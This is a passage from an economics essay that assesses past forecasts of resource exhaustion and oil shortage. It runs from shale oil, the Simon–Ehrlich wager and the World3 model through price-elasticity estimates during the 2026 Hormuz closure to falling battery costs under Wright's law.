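That changed when the price of oil rose to about $100 a barrel in 2008. At such prices, companies could afford to combine two existing techniques. Horizontal drilling turns the well sideways to run a long way through the oil-bearing layer instead of crossing it once. In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a crew pumps in water and sand under high pressure. The water cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open so the oil can flow. According to BIC Magazine's *Share of natural gas production in U.S. tight oil plays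 increased*, the two techniques together opened up these formations.

Tight oil output then rose from 0.8 million barrels a day in 2010 to 8.9 million in 2024, according to US Energy Information Administration (EIA) figures in Oilfield Technology's *Tight oil production in Permian drives growth in onshore contiguous US production*. Over the same period, output from older, mostly vertical wells in the same states fell from 2.6 million barrels a day to 2.1 million. A forecaster who fitted a declining curve to those older wells would have predicted their decline correctly but missed the growth in national output. American crude output reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, and in September 2026 the EIA forecast another record for the year in *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026*.

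Shale oil became profitable partly because drillers learned to get more oil from each well. Output set a record in 2025 even though oil had become cheaper, with Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaging $69 a barrel. According to the summary of *North American Shale and Tight Oil*, a collection from the energy research group EPRINC, output per well rose sharply even while companies used fewer rigs. The summary puts producers' break-even price at about $39 a barrel, up from $29 in 2020. General inflation accounts for much of that increase, but it may also mean that companies have already drilled many of their best sites.

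Tight oil's dependence on one region is another reason for caution. The Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico supplied 65% of the growth in tight oil between 2010 and 2024. If its output declines, total tight oil output could fall quickly unless another region or technique makes up the loss. Shale shows that high prices can enlarge reserves enormously, but the next period of high prices may not have the same effect.

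### Substitution and thrift

A higher price also leads people to use less of a material. Much copper, for example, goes into electrical wiring, where aluminum can replace it. Aluminum conducts electricity only about 60% as well, so the cable has to be thicker. But aluminum has less than a third of copper's density, so a cable with the same resistance weighs about half as much. A power company therefore saves on metal whenever a ton of aluminum costs less than two tons of copper. Most overhead power lines are now aluminum. Electricians still prefer copper inside buildings, where space is tight and aluminum joints can work loose.

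Telephone companies also replaced copper cables with glass fiber, and plumbers replaced copper pipes with plastic. Manufacturers used less new copper by making pipe walls thinner and melting down more scrap. Buyers switch at a different price for each use, so as copper gets more expensive, they stop using it first where it matters least. Batteries can replace oil in cars in the same way.

Meadows and colleagues accounted for this process in their detailed chromium model, which included rising prices, better mining technology and a shift to other metals. These extended the metal's projected life from 95 years to 125. But the researchers assumed that technology would eventually fail to make up for poorer ore. That may be right for some uses, such as stainless steel, which has no good replacement for chromium. They and their critics therefore disagreed about how fast people can find substitutes,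 which can't be determined from a reserve table.

### Hotelling's rule and the Simon–Ehrlich wager

If a resource really were a fixed stock, its price should give early warning. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out how. Suppose a mine owner can sell a ton of metal today for a profit of $100 and invest the money at 3%. A year later the owner has $103. Leaving the ton in the ground is better only if next year's profit will be more than $103. If owners expect it to be, they hold back supply, which raises today's price. If they expect less, they sell now, and today's price falls. The market settles when the profit per ton rises at the rate of interest *i*:

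*p*(*t*) = *p*(0)e^(*it*)

At 3% a year, the profit doubles every 23 years. When extraction is cheap compared with the selling price, the price itself should rise at nearly the same rate.

Meadows and colleagues thought that such price increases had begun. They reported that the price of mercury had risen by 500% in twenty years and that of lead by 300% in thirty, which works out at about 9% and 5% a year. The economist Julian Simon argued instead that raw materials become cheaper in the long run because people respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes, and he offered to bet on it.

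Paul Ehrlich accepted in 1980. He and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if it cost less. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and the basket lost 58% of its value. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

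Simon had taken the riskier side of the bet. He could win at most $1,000, if the metals became worthless, but his possible losses had no limit. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a short sale, a wager that an asset will fall in price. It concludes that Simon should have insisted on including as many resources as possible, because five metals might rise by chance even when resources in general were becoming cheaper. Ehrlich would also have lost a bet on a broader basket.

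The timing of the bet also favored Simon. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) replayed it in *Luck or skill?* with the same five metals for every starting year from 1900 on. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year windows, with an average real gain of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 84 windows lasting 25 years. The decade of the actual bet was one of the fifteen worst for him.

This result shows that Simon's win is weak evidence of growing abundance, but it is not much evidence of growing scarcity either. Neighboring windows share nine of their ten years, so the 99 results contain only about as much information as ten or eleven separate decades, and six wins in ten might happen by chance. The data also end in 2008, after a commodity boom that gave Ehrlich's side its best decade. In an earlier article, which Kiel and colleagues quote, McClintick and Emmett looked at separate decades and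 found that Simon would have won five out of ten, as well as a bet on the whole twentieth century.

The same figures fall well short of what Hotelling's rule predicts. With a real interest rate of 3%, the basket should have gained 34% in an average decade and 109% in 25 years. Kiel and colleagues found gains of 12.8% and 15%, and prices fell in more than a third of the decades. Over a century, the rule implies a nineteenfold increase, but the real price fell, so Simon would have won a bet of that length. Defenders of the rule can reply that it applies to profit, not price, and that falling extraction costs may have hidden a rising profit. But forecasts of exhaustion did not allow for costs that kept falling for a century.

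Prices also move for reasons unrelated to how much of a resource is left. In October 2026, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast an average Brent price of $96 for the year, up from $69 in 2025, because fighting had restricted exports from the Middle East. The result of a bet made in 2025 on the price of oil would therefore have depended partly on the war.

Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets in 1995. According to *Truth Serum*, an essay about the offer, Simon refused them all because they weren't really about human well-being. The objection was reasonable, but metal prices didn't directly measure well-being either.

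The famine forecasts are better evidence against Ehrlich than the wager, because he had warned about hunger. The brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a diplomat, also forecast famine in *Famine 1975!* (1967). They argued that the United States should stop sending food to countries it could not save, including India. They assumed that farmers could not raise harvests fast enough, but plant breeders had already developed short-stemmed wheat and rice that could carry heavier heads of grain without falling over, and so could use much more fertilizer. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1971. Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia in the 1970s killed millions of people, rather than hundreds of millions. Optimists also overreached, including one quoted by Meadows and colleagues who thought that humanity could end hunger "within a matter of a decade or two".

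### What *The Limits to Growth* claimed

The mistaken belief that the book predicted oil would run out by 1990 or 2000 also comes from the reserve table. Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* quotes a Foreign Affairs article that says the book claimed only 550 billion barrels remained and would be gone by 1990. The table lists 455 billion barrels, and the 1990 date comes from adding the 20-year lifetime it gives for those reserves to 1970. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) traces the misreading to a 1972 review and finds that even the United Nations Environment Programme later repeated it.

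Meadows and colleagues were partly to blame, since they wrote that the growth-adjusted index gives the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth continues. But two pages later they added that actual availability would depend on much more complicated factors. They themselves claimed that most of the important resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially.

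The book's main argument rests on a computer model called World3, which simulates population, industry, farming, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, the world of 1970 has enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows 4% a year, the reserve-lifetime formula gives 60 years instead, or until about 2030. As the best deposits run out, industry has to spend more of its capital on extraction, until too little is left to replace worn-out factories and industrial output falls. Farms that depend on fertilizer and fuel then produce less, and finally the population declines.

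Doubling the resources in the model avoids the shortage, but the extra industry then pollutes so much that food production collapses. Meadows and colleagues then added recycling, pollution control, higher crop yields and better birth control. Each change postponed the decline or altered its cause, but growth still ended before 2100. They concluded that technology alone could not prevent the decline. They did not treat the exact timing as meaningful, but according to Herrington the turning points in all the book's graphs come after 2000.

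### The critics of World3

The economist Robert Solow objected in 1973 that World3 had no price mechanism. Scarcity should raise the price of a resource, which encourages substitutes, and governments can tax or regulate pollution. The history of oil and copper supports him on resources, but he was less right about pollution. A mine's owner charges for ore, but nobody owns the atmosphere, so its price can't rise as it fills with carbon dioxide. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, including the damage that fuel prices leave out, amount to 6.4% of world economic output. After it became clear around 1990 that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed, Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, came to argue that growth would end because of pollution, mainly greenhouse gases.

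In *Computation and the Human Predicament*, the science writer Hayes (2012) translated the model's roughly 150 equations into a modern programming language and came away with no more confidence in its forecasts than before. The equations contain more than 400 constants and starting values, many of them rough estimates, and Meadows and colleagues gave no statistical analysis of the possible errors. The model also combines coal, iron, diamonds and building stone into a single resource. This is too optimistic because it lets any material substitute for any other, but also too pessimistic because nothing from outside the stock, such as sunlight, can replace it.

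Other critics showed in the 1970s that small changes to the model's constants could greatly alter the results. Graham Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, later repeated those experiments and confirmed this, but found that the altered runs still ended in overshoot and collapse. The forecast of collapse is therefore more robust than its timing. This helps the book's defenders only if the equations are right, since a model with a fixed stock and persistent growth will always overshoot.

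### Comparisons with what happened

Several researchers have compared the model with real data. Turner (2008) found that thirty years of history matched the book's standard run better than two more optimistic runs, and he reached the same conclusion in his 2012 and 2014 updates.

Herrington used a 2004 version of the model and compared ten variables, including population, food and industrial output, with four scenarios. She counted a scenario as a closest fit if it matched better than the others and stayed within set margins, usually 20% for the level and 50% for the rate of change. When scenarios tied, she counted each of them.

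| Scenario | Assumptions | Result in the model | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Historical trends continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Double resources | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Double resources and very fast innovation | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilized world | The same technology and a deliberate end to growth | No collapse | 3 |

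The study attracted attention because its two best-fitting scenarios both have growth stopping within about a decade of 2020. But the two scenarios barely differ before 2020, so a good fit up to then is weak evidence of what comes next. Herrington also scaled several data series to match the model in 1990, which makes a close fit in later years easier to achieve. Her resource data could not distinguish the standard run from the run with double resources, because she measured resources as the fraction remaining since 1900, and on that scale both runs follow the same curve.

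In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues refitted the model, using a computer to adjust 35 of its parameters to match about fifty years of data as closely as possible. This reduced the average error by 18% compared with the standard run. In the refitted model, resource depletion causes collapse between 2024 and 2030.

Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The average lifetime of industrial capital rose from 2 years to 15, and the delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to more than 110. The fraction of working-age people in the labor force was 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. The fit also worsened for food and human welfare. These are signs that the computer was adjusting numbers to match curves rather than measuring how the world works. Nebel and colleagues warn that the date of the peak is unreliable, because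 resources and pollution are the hardest parts of the model to compare with data. They add that the model's relationships may no longer hold once a decline begins.

In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, Warm (2026) reran their model and got a sharp fall in industrial output by 2025 at the latest. No such slump occurred. Warm, who accepts the book's general argument, blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for distorting the data. Using motor vehicle production as a stand-in for all industry, he raised the model's initial resources from 1.3 trillion tons to 1.55 trillion, which moved the peak to about 2026.

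Colin Campbell had similarly raised his estimate of total oil as the date of each predicted peak passed. Warm at least says what would count as evidence. He tried three values for the resource total and found that vehicle production so far is consistent with all of them, so choosing between them depends on how many vehicles the world makes between 2026 and 2028.

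## Whether economies could cope without cheap oil

High prices eventually bring more oil and more substitutes, but companies need years to develop a large field, and many people keep a car for a decade or more. In the meantime, economies have to manage with the oil they can get. Many forecasters in the 1970s and 2000s thought economies couldn't do this and expected serious damage long before the oil ran out.

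### The gap forecasts of 1977

Forecasters in the 1970s often used gap forecasting, in which they projected demand from economic growth, projected supply separately from fields and reserves, and called the difference a shortage. In a market, a change in price closes such a gap. If buyers want 50 barrels and sellers have 45, the price rises until some buyers drop out. The gap leads to queues at filling stations only where a government holds the price down, as the United States did in the 1970s. A projected gap is therefore a forecast that the price will rise by an unspecified amount.

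In an outlook published in April 1977, the CIA expected world demand for oil to approach productive capacity by the early 1980s and substantially exceed it by 1985, unless people conserved far more energy. It calculated that by 1985 demand for OPEC oil would reach 47 to 51 million barrels a day, and that the Soviet Union and its allies would need to import at least 3.5 million barrels a day.

President Carter gave the same warning on television that month. He added that if oil use kept growing by 5% a year, the world could use up its proven reserves by the end of the 1980s. Even on his own assumptions, this date was too early. Published reserves were about 600 billion barrels, which by the reserve-lifetime formula would have lasted 17 years at that growth rate, until about 1994.

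The Workshop on Alternative Energy Strategies, an international group led by Carroll Wilson of MIT, concluded in 1977 that oil supply would fall short of demand before 2000, most probably between 1985 and 1995, even if the real price of oil rose by half.

The price soon rose by more than that, roughly doubling in real terms when the Iranian revolution of 1979 cut exports. Power companies switched from oil to coal, gas and uranium, drivers bought more efficient cars, and new fields in Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea increased supply. In 1985 the world used no more oil than in 1977. OPEC produced about 16 million barrels a day, a third of the demand the CIA had forecast for its oil, and the Soviet Union was still exporting oil. The price collapsed in 1986, and by 1995 oil cost about half as much in real terms as in 1977.

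The CIA and Carter both made their forecasts conditional on consumption, so they can claim that people averted the shortage. Fuel-economy standards for American cars helped, but much of the saving in oil was a response to higher prices. Those prices rose because of the Iranian revolution, not because the world had reached the limit of its production capacity. The savings also lasted after the price fell. From 1986 to 1995 oil was cheaper in real terms than in 1977, and the shortage the Workshop had forecast still didn't appear.

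### The dependence argument

A stronger case for pessimism is that even a temporary gap could do harm. Trucks, ships and planes run almost entirely on oil, and a haulage company that needs diesel this month can't use coal or uranium instead, however plentiful they are. The National Interest's *Thinking Seriously* therefore calls the coming problem a "liquids crisis" rather than a general energy crisis.

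In the spring of 2026, after war had closed the Strait of Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, the economist Paul Krugman argued in *The Harm from Hormuz* that if less oil is available, people have to burn less. They can switch to another fuel, switch to activities that need less oil, or produce and consume less. Because the first two are slow, a recession has to bring about much of the reduction. On this view, forecasters should start with the missing barrels and expect the price to rise until demand has fallen enough, rather than guess a price and then ask what it does to the economy.

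Krugman's evidence came from the 1973 oil shock. By 1975, world oil use was about 17.5% below its previous trend, and output was about 7.5% below trend. If oil use normally moves in step with output, the slump explains 7.5 of the 17.5 points, and people saved the other 10 in about two years by adapting to use less oil for each dollar of output.

The best-known official version of the dependence argument is the Hirsch report of 2005, which Robert Hirsch, Roger Bezdek and Robert Wendling wrote for the US Department of Energy. They examined how long the world would need to prepare for a peak in oil production, without choosing a date for it. They assumed a crash program of more efficient vehicles, better recovery from old fields, and liquid fuel from tar sands, coal and natural gas. They estimated that if the program began only at the peak, the world would be short of liquid fuel for more than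 twenty years. If it began ten years earlier, the shortage would last about ten years, and with twenty years' notice the world might avoid one. They warned that without timely preparation, the economic, social and political damage would be unprecedented.

Hirsch and his colleagues assumed that demand would keep growing by 2% a year and that output would fall by 2% a year after the peak. After ten years, demand would be 22% above its level at the peak and supply 18% below, so supply would fall a third short of demand. This calculation uses the gap method again, with demand that grows whatever the price. The report's argument about timing is better, because a country can't replace its trucks and refineries in a year or two. But total output has not yet begun the lasting decline they assumed, so their scenario remains untested. Their crash program included neither shale oil nor battery cars.

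In 2000 the American engineer Richard Duncan predicted that industrial civilization would end by about 2030, when energy use per person would have fallen to 37% of its peak. He expected the steep part of the decline to begin around 2012, with permanent blackouts spreading across the world. In 2012, energy use per person was higher than in 1979, when Duncan thought it had peaked for good.

Many people who followed the subject expected a milder outcome. According to *The Peak Oil Crisis* (2014), a Falls Church News-Press column sympathetic to the theory, around 2004 they expected oil output to stop growing, shortages and higher prices to follow, and a major depression to come last. Conventional output leveled off and prices rose, but by 2014 the world economy had recovered from the 2009 recession and was growing, with oil at about $100 a barrel.

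### From a shortfall to a price

The damage a shortage does depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price changes by 1%. For oil, this elasticity is low in the short run. In March 2026, Brooks collected estimates in *How high will oil prices go?* that include 0.14 and 0.18, leaving off the minus sign. At an elasticity of 0.15, a 10% price rise reduces consumption by only 1.5%.

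Forecasters run this relationship backwards. If supply falls by a fraction *s*, the elasticity is *ε*, and nobody can produce more in the short run, the proportional price rise is roughly

*s*/*ε*

A shortfall of 10% and an elasticity of 0.15 give 0.10/0.15, or 67%. But this simple division is accurate only for small changes. If the elasticity stays the same all the way up, each further cut in consumption takes a larger rise in dollars than the one before, and the ratio of the new price to the old one is

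(1 − *s*)^(−1/*ε*)

For the same shortfall this is 0.9^(−6.67), or 2.02, so the price rises by about 100%. The formulas diverge quickly as the shortfall grows. This table starts from a price of $65 a barrel:

| Shortfall | Elasticity | Price by simple division | Price at constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.20 | $91 | $99 |
| 10% | 0.15 | $108 | $131 |
| 12% | 0.15 | $117 | $152 |
| 16% | 0.10 | $169 | $372 |

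The choice of formula explains much of a public disagreement in 2026. Krugman's *The Oil Crisis is About to Get Physical* considered shortfalls of 8% to 16%, elasticities of 0.1 to 0.2 and a starting price of $65. The resulting prices ranged from $99 to $372, which matches the constant-elasticity formula. The economist Robin Brooks instead divided the shortfall by the elasticity to get the percentage price rise, and thought $150 was a stretch. With a 12% shortfall and an elasticity of 0.15, switching from Brooks's formula to the constant-elasticity one raises the forecast from $117 to $152. Economists estimate elasticities mostly from much smaller disturbances, so neither formula has been shown to work for a loss of 16%.

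### Four oil shocks compared

The table gives approximate figures for the four largest tests of the dependence argument. Oil prices are yearly averages in roughly today's dollars. Oil intensity is the number of barrels used per $1,000 of world output at 2015 prices.

| Shock | Largest loss of supply, million barrels a day | Price before and after | Oil intensity | World economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
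| 1973 | 4.3 (7% of world supply) | $25 in 1973, $75 in 1974 | 0.9 | From 6% in 1973 to under 1% in 1975 |
| 1979 | 5.6 (8%) | $70 in 1978, $145 in 1980 | 0.8 | From 4% in 1979 to under 1% in 1982 |
| 2008 | None, but output stopped growing | $50 in 2003, $145 in 2008 | 0.5 | From 4% in 2007 to −1% in 2009 |
| 2026 | Over 14 (about 14%) | $70 in 2025, $95 in 2026 (forecast) | 0.4 | 3% in 2026 (forecast) |

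The 2008 oil shock is the most relevant to peak oil because it happened without a loss of supply. According to Hamilton (2009), the real price of oil tripled between the end of 2001 and the middle of 2007, then reached $145 in July 2008 before collapsing. He attributed the rise to strong demand, especially from Asia, and stagnant production. He also argued that without the oil shock, economists would probably not have called the first year of the American slump a recession. This supports the claim that a modest shortfall can do real harm, although the later and deeper part of the slump followed bank failures.

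The earlier recessions also had more than one cause. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Mark Watson argued in 1997 that much of the damage after oil shocks came from central banks raising interest rates to fight inflation. If they were right, those recessions were worse than a lack of oil alone would have made them.

A loss of oil supply more than three times as large as that of 1973 has so far done less damage. One reason is that oil matters less to the world economy than it did. At the average price forecast for 2026, the world spends about 3% of its income on oil, compared with about 7% in 1980. But a loss can still do harm when oil is a small share of spending, because trucks can't run without diesel, however cheap it is. Krugman adds that people have already cut the oil use that was easiest to replace, so the rest may be harder to cut quickly.

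### The Hormuz disruption of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped. About 20 million barrels a day of crude and refined products, a fifth of the world's supply, had passed through it. By May, Gulf producers had halted more than 14 million barrels a day of production, which the IEA called an unprecedented supply shock, according to Reuters' *Global oil supply to plunge below demand this year on Iran war* (2026).

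Many people expected a catastrophe. Bittle (2026) recounts in *Why the Iran war hasn't caused a global oil crisis* that Australia prepared for fuel rationing, European airlines warned of mass cancellations and Goldman Sachs predicted widespread shortages. By mid-March, forecasts of $150 or even $200 a barrel were common. Official forecasters made the opposite mistake. On March 10 the EIA (2026) expected Brent to average $79 for the year, $17 below its October forecast.

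Brooks argued in March that markets had already priced in a very large loss of oil. If half of the Gulf's oil stayed off the market, the world would lose about 10 million barrels a day, or 10% of its supply. He calculated that this justified a price rise of 60% to 70%, which would take oil from the prewar price of $68 he used in *How much does an Embargo spike Oil Prices?* to between $109 and $116.

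Brent futures, which are contracts for later delivery, reached $126.41 on April 30 before settling at $114.01, according to London South East. That day John Evans of the oil broker PVM advised anyone who doubted that Brent could reach $150 to "look away now", Alex Lawler reported for Reuters. The futures price never came near $150.

Several things kept it down. The oil market had been in surplus before the war. IEA members announced an emergency release of more than 400 million barrels from government stocks, the largest ever. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more crude through pipelines that bypass the strait. Importers also found other sellers. South Korea, for example, replaced most of its lost Saudi oil with oil from Canada and elsewhere, at a higher price.

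The biggest surprise was how much China cut its seaborne crude imports. They fell by more than 5 million barrels a day through June, to over 40% below their prewar level, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations*. That cut offset more than a third of the oil that Gulf producers had shut in. Worldwide, oil demand in the second quarter was 4.9 million barrels a day lower than a year before, according to the IEA's August 2026 *Oil Market Report*.

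The world economy kept growing. In July the International Monetary Fund still forecast growth of 3% for 2026, assuming no major escalation. In the spring Krugman had said a global recession was more likely than not if the strait stayed closed for another three months. The strait partly reopened in June, so his condition was not quite met, but it was closed long enough that the continued growth counts somewhat against his forecast.

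The growth figure does not show how much hardship there was. Asia gets 60% of its imported oil and gas from the Middle East. *Is Hindsight 20/20?* (Bousso, 2026) describes how governments there ordered four-day weeks, working from home and limits on travel, and how some factories shut down. Fuel prices in Nigeria rose by nearly 50%, and Bangladesh's budget deficit and external balance worsened. Richer importers coped partly by outbidding poorer ones, so the flexibility that protected South Korea made oil more expensive for everyone else. The price of crude also understates what consumers paid. The May edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) found that the price of jet fuel had nearly tripled after exports from the Middle East stopped.

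### A May timeline and a June verdict

In May, Brooks and his colleague Ben Harris tried to work out how long the cushions would last. Their calculation, in Brookings' *The timing of the impending crude crisis* (2026), covers crude oil alone:

| | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Crude through the strait before the war | 15.0 |
| Still passing after the United States blockaded Iran in April | 1.5 |
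| Loss | 13.5 |
| Lasting offsets: spare pipeline capacity (5.7) and the prewar surplus (0.7) | 6.4 |
| Remaining shortfall | 7.1 |

Temporary supplies were covering part of the remaining shortfall. Emergency stocks provided 2.5 million barrels a day, and Russian and Iranian crude stored on tankers had added 1.6 million and 1.3 million barrels a day, respectively, for a few weeks each. Brooks and Harris expected all these supplies to run out by mid-July. They wrote that Brent could be $120 a barrel if the strait had not reopened by the end of June, and could approach $150 once markets expected the temporary supplies to run out.

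On June 16, with a peace deal close, Brooks (2026) wrote in *Requiem for $200 Oil* that the case for $200 "was never really there". He said that standard elasticities had justified a rise of at most 80%, to about $125, and that market participants had been far more resourceful than the pessimists assumed. He rejected the idea that stockpiles had only delayed the spike, noting that the price had not stayed above $125 even in March, when there were no peace talks.

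He was right about $200, but the verdict was too confident in other respects. In his own timeline from May, he had allowed for nearly $150 if the closure continued, because stocks would be depleted. The March price is poor evidence about stocks. Tankers take four to six weeks to sail from the Gulf to major markets, so deliveries around the world had not yet fallen, as Krugman pointed out at the time. The 80% ceiling is higher than the 60% to 70% that Brooks had calculated in March.

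The May forecast also has a weakness. Its prices match the result of dividing a 16% shortfall by an elasticity of 0.15 and applying that percentage increase to a starting price of about $72. But 7.1 million barrels a day is 16% only of internationally traded crude. It is about 7% of world oil production, which would imply a price of about $106. Using 16% makes sense only if people in oil-producing countries don't cut back when the world price rises. Some governments do shield their citizens from the increase, but American drivers, for example, pay more when oil is scarce in Asia.

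The timeline as Brooks and Harris stated it went untested, because the United States and Iran agreed in June to reopen the strait. On June 24 Brent settled at $73.74, its lowest since before the war, according to AsiaOne's *Brent settles at lowest since before start of Iran war* (2026). Oil & Gas Journal reported that world supply rebounded by 4.1 million barrels a day that month, but that fighting resumed in early July.

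Prices then climbed again, with futures passing $116 on October 23, according to The Jakarta Post's *Brent oil tops $116, highest since late April* (2026). The spot price, which buyers pay for cargoes about to load, averaged $124 in October, the highest for any month since July 2022. EIA linked the rise to falling inventories and continued attacks on tankers. With an average that high, the spot price almost certainly exceeded Brooks's $125 ceiling on some days, although futures stayed below it.

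Brooks thought instead that the high price mostly reflected fear of renewed war. In *Debunking the Latest Oil Price Myths*, published on October 21, he argued that Gulf exports were only 10% below their prewar level and that supply had "essentially normalized", though he conceded that his analysis might be wrong. Chinn (2026), in *Front Month Brent Futures near 2022 Peak Level*, found Brooks's logic sensible but added that the war had already brought big surprises, so traders might reasonably allow for worse ones.

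By early December the fear had partly subsided. Brent settled at $91.63 on December 4, and Gulf loadings in November were above 80% of their prewar level, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls after US employment declines, crude inventories build* (2026). But *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) reported that five tankers had struck mines in the strait within about two days at the start of the month. Analysts at the bank ING expected a growing surplus in 2027, while those at BMI Research thought repeated attacks could push prices higher.

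A second closure of the strait would also begin with less oil in storage. Blum (2026) reports in *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* that the IEA counted 2.8 billion barrels of lost supply by November, nearly four weeks of world consumption, and that the American emergency reserve was at its lowest level in 44 years. Bousso thinks the market was coping only temporarily and might have reached a tipping point if the strait had stayed closed in June.

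The Hormuz closure is therefore strong evidence that the world can lose a tenth of its oil for a few months without wrecking the economy. It is weaker evidence about a permanent decline, which governments can't cover from storage and buyers can't wait out. In *Oil Prices, Exhaustible Resources, and Economic Growth*, Hamilton (2012) also had to rely on temporary disruptions when he considered what a lasting fall in output might do.

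A permanent decline would also be slower. If world output fell by 2% a year, as Hirsch and his colleagues assumed, it would take seven or eight years to fall by as much as the Gulf producers cut within weeks. Demand becomes more elastic over such a period, as people replace vehicles and boilers. If elasticity reached 0.5, a 10% shortfall would raise the price by about 20% instead of 67%. Whether elasticity could rise that far depends mainly on whether drivers have an affordable alternative to oil, which they lacked in 1973 and 2005.

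## Why battery costs fell faster than forecast

Before about 2010, most people who worried about oil assumed that drivers would not get an affordable alternative in time. In 2005, the American writer James Howard Kunstler argued in *The Long Emergency* that no combination of other fuels could keep the United States running as it had on oil.

This view was reasonable, because electric cars had recently failed. In 1990 California's air regulator ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they offered in the state emission-free by 1998, and 10% by 2003, which in practice meant battery cars. The batteries of the time were heavy, expensive and short-lived, and in 1996 the regulator dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002.

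Official forecasters remained cautious for much longer. In 2015 OPEC expected 46 million electric cars on the world's roads in 2040. A year later it raised the figure to 266 million, and the actual number passed 46 million in 2024. Some enthusiasts were too optimistic. Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault and Nissan, predicted that electric cars would take 10% of the world market by 2020, but their share was only about 4%, even counting plug-in hybrids. Sales forecasts were sometimes too low and sometimes too high, while forecasts of battery costs were mostly too high.

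### Wright's law

The battery is the main reason an electric car costs more to build than a gasoline car. Manufacturers quote its cost per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage. A mid-sized car needs about 60 kWh, so its battery pack costs $60,000 at $1,000 per kWh and $6,000 at $100.

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalizes this pattern to the unit cost of any product. If a unit costs *C*₀ when cumulative production is *Q*₀, its cost at a later total *Q* is

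*C* = *C*₀(*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*b*)

Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a *b* of 0.32. Starting from $1,000 per kWh, it gives these costs:

| Doublings | Cumulative production, relative to the start | Cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | $800 |
| 2 | 4 | $640 |
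| 3 | 8 | $512 |
| 5 | 32 | $328 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $107 |

A new industry can increase its cumulative production a thousandfold quickly because it starts from almost nothing. Costs fall by 20% a year if cumulative production doubles every year, but by only 7% a year if it doubles every three years. Costs therefore fall more slowly as an industry matures, even if the learning rate stays the same.

Small differences in the learning rate greatly change how much production is needed to reach a given cost. To cut costs from $1,000 to $150 per kWh, manufacturers would have to increase cumulative production about 40-fold at a learning rate of 30%, 360-fold at 20%, 6,000-fold at 14% and more than a millionfold at 9%.

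The law describes a correlation that has several possible explanations. Workers and engineers may learn by making things, and larger factories may spread their fixed costs over more units. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions the possibility that the prospect of profits in a large market attracts more research. Causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. A government that subsidizes sales to cut costs is betting that production causes at least part of the decline.

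### Forecasts of battery costs and what happened

*Rapidly falling costs of battery packs for electric vehicles* (Nykvist and Nilsson, 2015) was the first systematic check on cost estimates for car batteries. Nykvist and Nilsson collected 85 estimates from journals, consultants, news reports and manufacturers, and used the 53 unique ones. The industry's average cost fell by about 14% a year, from above $1,000 per kWh in 2007 to about $410 in 2014, when the leading carmakers were already paying about $300. Costs in 2014 were probably below the average forecast for 2020.

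One group of analysts admitted in Sustainability Matters' *Battery costs drop even faster as electric car sales continue to rise* that they had not expected battery costs to fall to $410 until 2018 or to $300 until 2022.

The estimates were uncertain because carmakers keep battery costs secret. The 95% range for the 2014 average was $250 to $670. Nykvist and Nilsson thought part of the 14% annual decline came from correcting earlier estimates that were too high. They considered the leading manufacturers' slower decline of 8% a year a better guide to the future.

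Forecasts from the early 2010s can be compared with the average battery pack prices that the research company BloombergNEF publishes each December. *EV battery costs declining faster than expected* (2015) reports Navigant Research's forecast, and Nykvist and Nilsson report McKinsey's.

| Forecaster | Year forecast | Forecast, $ per kWh | BloombergNEF average, $ per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2012 | 2020 | 200 | 137 |
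| McKinsey, 2012 | 2025 | 160 | 108 |
| Navigant, 2013 | 2020 | 180 | 137 |
| Nykvist and Nilsson, 2015 | 2017–18 | 230 | 209 in 2017, 176 in 2018 |

McKinsey's forecast was the most optimistic that Nykvist and Nilsson found among analysts outside universities, but it was still almost 50% too high for both years. These comparisons ignore inflation, which would make the errors larger. The forecasters expected a steep fall but underestimated it. Packs for battery-electric cars averaged $99 in 2025, well below the $150 at which Nykvist and Nilsson said people commonly expected such cars to compete on cost. If the leaders' $300 had fallen by 8% a year from 2014, it would have reached $120 by 2025, so extending the trend would have been more accurate than McKinsey's forecast.

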